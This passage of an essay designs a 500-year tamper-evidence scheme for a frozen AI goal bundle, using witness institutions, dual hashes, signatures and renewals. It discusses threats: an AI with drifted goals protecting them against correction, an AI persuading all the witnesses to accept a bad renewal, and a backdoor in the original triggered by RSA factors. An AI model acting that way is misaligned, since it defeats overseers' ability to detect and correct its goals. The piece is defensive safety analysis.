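Tomasik cites Stephen Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and would resist an arsonist's attempt to make it enjoy burning them. An AI that still had its original goals would similarly want to protect the bundle. If its goals had drifted, it would want to protect the new ones, and the old bundle would threaten them. The AI would therefore be a trustworthy custodian only while its goals matched the bundle, which is when the bundle is least needed.

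The laboratory that prepares the bundle is also a potential attacker, because it could make two versions with the same hash and reveal the second one later. The people who forged MD5 signatures had to fit their collision data into a public key. Network weights look like noise, so two terabytes of them would provide almost unlimited room to hide such data.

### A protection scheme for 500 years

Suppose the laboratory freezes the bundle in 2026 and wants any tampering to remain detectable until 2526. Sixteen institutions in different countries each keep a full copy and act as witnesses. They maintain one record of signed timestamps and another of digests printed in newspapers and deposited in libraries.

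The signed record uses SHA-512 and the printed one uses SHA3-512, so that a shortcut for attacking one design should leave the other intact. Under the earlier assumptions about computing costs, finding a second preimage for a two-terabyte file would become affordable around 2340 with SHA-256 and around 2854 with SHA-512.

The witnesses publish a fresh random number after the laboratory has handed over the bundle, and everyone hashes that number followed by the bundle. Because the laboratory doesn't know the number beforehand, it can't prepare a second bundle with the same hashes in advance. If the witnesses timestamp the result within a day, the laboratory would have only that day to find a collision in both hash functions, whereas the SHA-1 chosen-prefix collision took two months.

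For the signed record, each witness uses the 256-bit version of SLH-DSA, which relies only on a hash function. RSA and elliptic curves are already unsuitable, and lattice signatures are more likely to fail suddenly, as SIKE and Rainbow did. Each witness still adds an ML-DSA signature, in case SLH-DSA's construction has another mistake like the one NIST's researchers found in 2022. A checker must require both signatures to be valid. Eleven pairs of signatures at each of 100 renewals take up about 38 megabytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the bundle.

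The witnesses renew both records every five years. A five-year cycle would have fitted at least one renewal into MD5's eight years of warning and at least two into SHA-1's twelve. A ten-year cycle could have missed MD5's warning period. At each renewal, every witness rereads the bundle and checks it against the old digests before computing new ones. Reading two terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, so computing time would allow far more frequent renewals. The practical limit is coordinating sixteen institutions, and each renewal also gives a dishonest custodian another chance to swap the file.

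Some warnings will be too short for that schedule, as HAWK's was, so any three witnesses can call an emergency renewal.

A renewal needs signatures from eleven of the sixteen witnesses. An attacker who controls five can't reach eleven without honest witnesses' signatures, and the other eleven can still renew without him. Any two groups of eleven share at least six members, so two conflicting versions can't both get enough signatures unless an honest witness signs both.

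Much of this follows a system that libraries have used to preserve electronic journals. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes how each library periodically asks a sample of others to hash their copies. If the answers overwhelmingly disagree with its own copy, the library fetches a replacement from one that disagreed. If the vote is close, the system alerts a person. The system deliberately works slowly, because an archive never needs rapid change and slowing an attack gives people time to notice it. In simulations, an attacker who instantly captured a third of the libraries and kept attacking for decades raised the chance of a reader seeing a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%.

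That would be a good result for a journal but is too risky for an AI's goals. The sixteen witnesses should therefore compare copies every three months and never repair one automatically. Any mismatch goes to people, who check the copies against the printed digests before restoring anything. The witnesses should also avoid long-term secrets and use independently written software, two other principles of Maniatis and colleagues. Each witness makes new signing keys for every renewal, has the others record the public keys, and destroys the old private ones. The checking programs run on machines that the AI neither operates nor maintains.

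### The chance of lasting 500 years

Five hundred years contain 100 five-year intervals. If all protection fails with probability p in each interval, the chain survives with probability (1 − p)^100.

| Protection | Chance of surviving 500 years |
|---|---|
| One, failing in 0.1% of intervals | 90% |
| One, failing in 1% of intervals | 37% |
| Two independent, each failing in 1%, with repairs at every renewal | 99% |
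| Two independent, each failing in 1%, with no repairs | 60% |
| Two, each failing in 1%, with a tenth of failures shared | 90% |
| Two, each failing in 1%, with half of failures shared | 60% |

Two independent protections do so well because both have to fail in the same interval, and the chance of that is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. But this holds only if the witnesses notice when one fails and replace it by the next renewal. If nobody repairs anything, each protection has a 63% chance of failing within the 500 years, and the chance that both do is about 40%. An undisclosed attack could leave a failure unrepaired, because people don't replace an algorithm they believe is sound.

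Failures that disable both protections at once matter even more. If a tenth of each protection's failures also disable the other, the pair is only about as good as a single protection that fails in 0.1% of intervals. A third or fourth protection with the same shared weakness would barely help. The money would be better spent making the two existing records less alike, for example by giving them separate staff and funding.

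These failure rates are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones yet. A single protection would need to fail less than once in 50,000 years to have a 99% chance of survival. Digital timestamps have appeared in newspapers only since the early 1990s, which is about seven five-year intervals. Even if all seven had passed without a failure, a method with a 35% chance of failing in each interval would have a 5% chance of achieving the same record.

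### When one AI system can attack everything

The two records rely on different mathematics, but the same attacker may be working on both. In the past, an expert on hash functions was unlikely to break both a hash function and a lattice signature in the same year. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced new attacks on ciphers, HAWK and structured lattices within about four months. A much stronger system might find weaknesses in several unrelated schemes within one five-year interval, and its owner might keep them secret.

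It could also succeed without breaking the mathematics. Ten of the fourteen full-strength breaks that Fluri and colleagues reported came from programming errors. If the witnesses all used the same AI model to write their supposedly independent checking programs, those programs could share a mistake. An AI that advised all sixteen institutions would be a worse shared weakness, because it could persuade them all to accept the same bad renewal.

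Defenders can use AI too. Each algorithm has to last only until the next renewal, so they can choose it using tools from roughly the same period as the attacker's. They can search a scheme for weaknesses before adopting it, as happened by luck with HAWK, and use computer-checked proofs to remove errors from a checking program that rarely needs to change.

The attacker still needs only one workable route, and he can keep it secret. If his private models are two years ahead of the public ones, the archive is in danger whenever they can find a break that the public models can't yet find. Defenders probably gain at least as much from AI as attackers do when it comes to hash functions. They do less well with public-key signatures, where one new idea can remove most of the security. They probably do worst with institutions, because better mathematics won't stop an official from taking a bribe or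 a government from closing an archive.

For these reasons, the 99% figure is too optimistic for the scheme as a whole. If between a tenth and a half of serious failures affected both records, it would fall to between 60% and 90%, even if each record failed in only 1% of intervals. The printed record is the best defence against a single powerful AI, because an attacker who can't find second preimages has to replace paper in many libraries, which greater intelligence makes only a little easier.

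### What a valid record cannot guarantee

The scheme can't prevent anyone from changing a running AI's goals. If the witnesses check every three months, an altered system could act on its new goals for most of that time before anyone noticed. A system that controls weapons or power grids could do irreversible harm in a day, so it would need to check the digest every time it loads the file, using hardware it can't modify.

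A digest also can't restore the original, because it contains only 64 bytes and the bundle contains two trillion. If a war or a shared software fault destroyed all sixteen copies, people could use the printed digest to recognise a genuine copy if one turned up, but not to rebuild the bundle. Error correction and scattered copies are therefore still necessary, even though they don't stop an attacker.

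Whoever controls the verifier can ignore the result. A new regime could make the official verifier report that every file is valid, or it could announce that it has replaced the goals. People abroad could prove that the file had changed, but they might be unable to make the regime restore it. The scheme makes changes harder to hide, but it relies on somebody with enough power to object when they are discovered.

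Unchanged data can also produce different behaviour. Before the reference mind could judge anything in 2526, it would have to learn about a world its makers never imagined, and the choice of facts could influence its answers. The Forethought version suggests giving many fresh copies the same question, with the evidence in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. This would reveal some kinds of manipulation, but not a bias that every copy shares. The recorded test answers would show only that the bundle still answers those questions as it did in 2026.

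The original might also contain a backdoor. An AI could behave well on every input its testers are able to produce and badly on one they can't, such as a message containing the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit RSA number. The digest would still match, because the backdoor was already in the original. Testers in 2026 can't trigger it because they can't factor the number, but anyone with a large enough quantum computer could.
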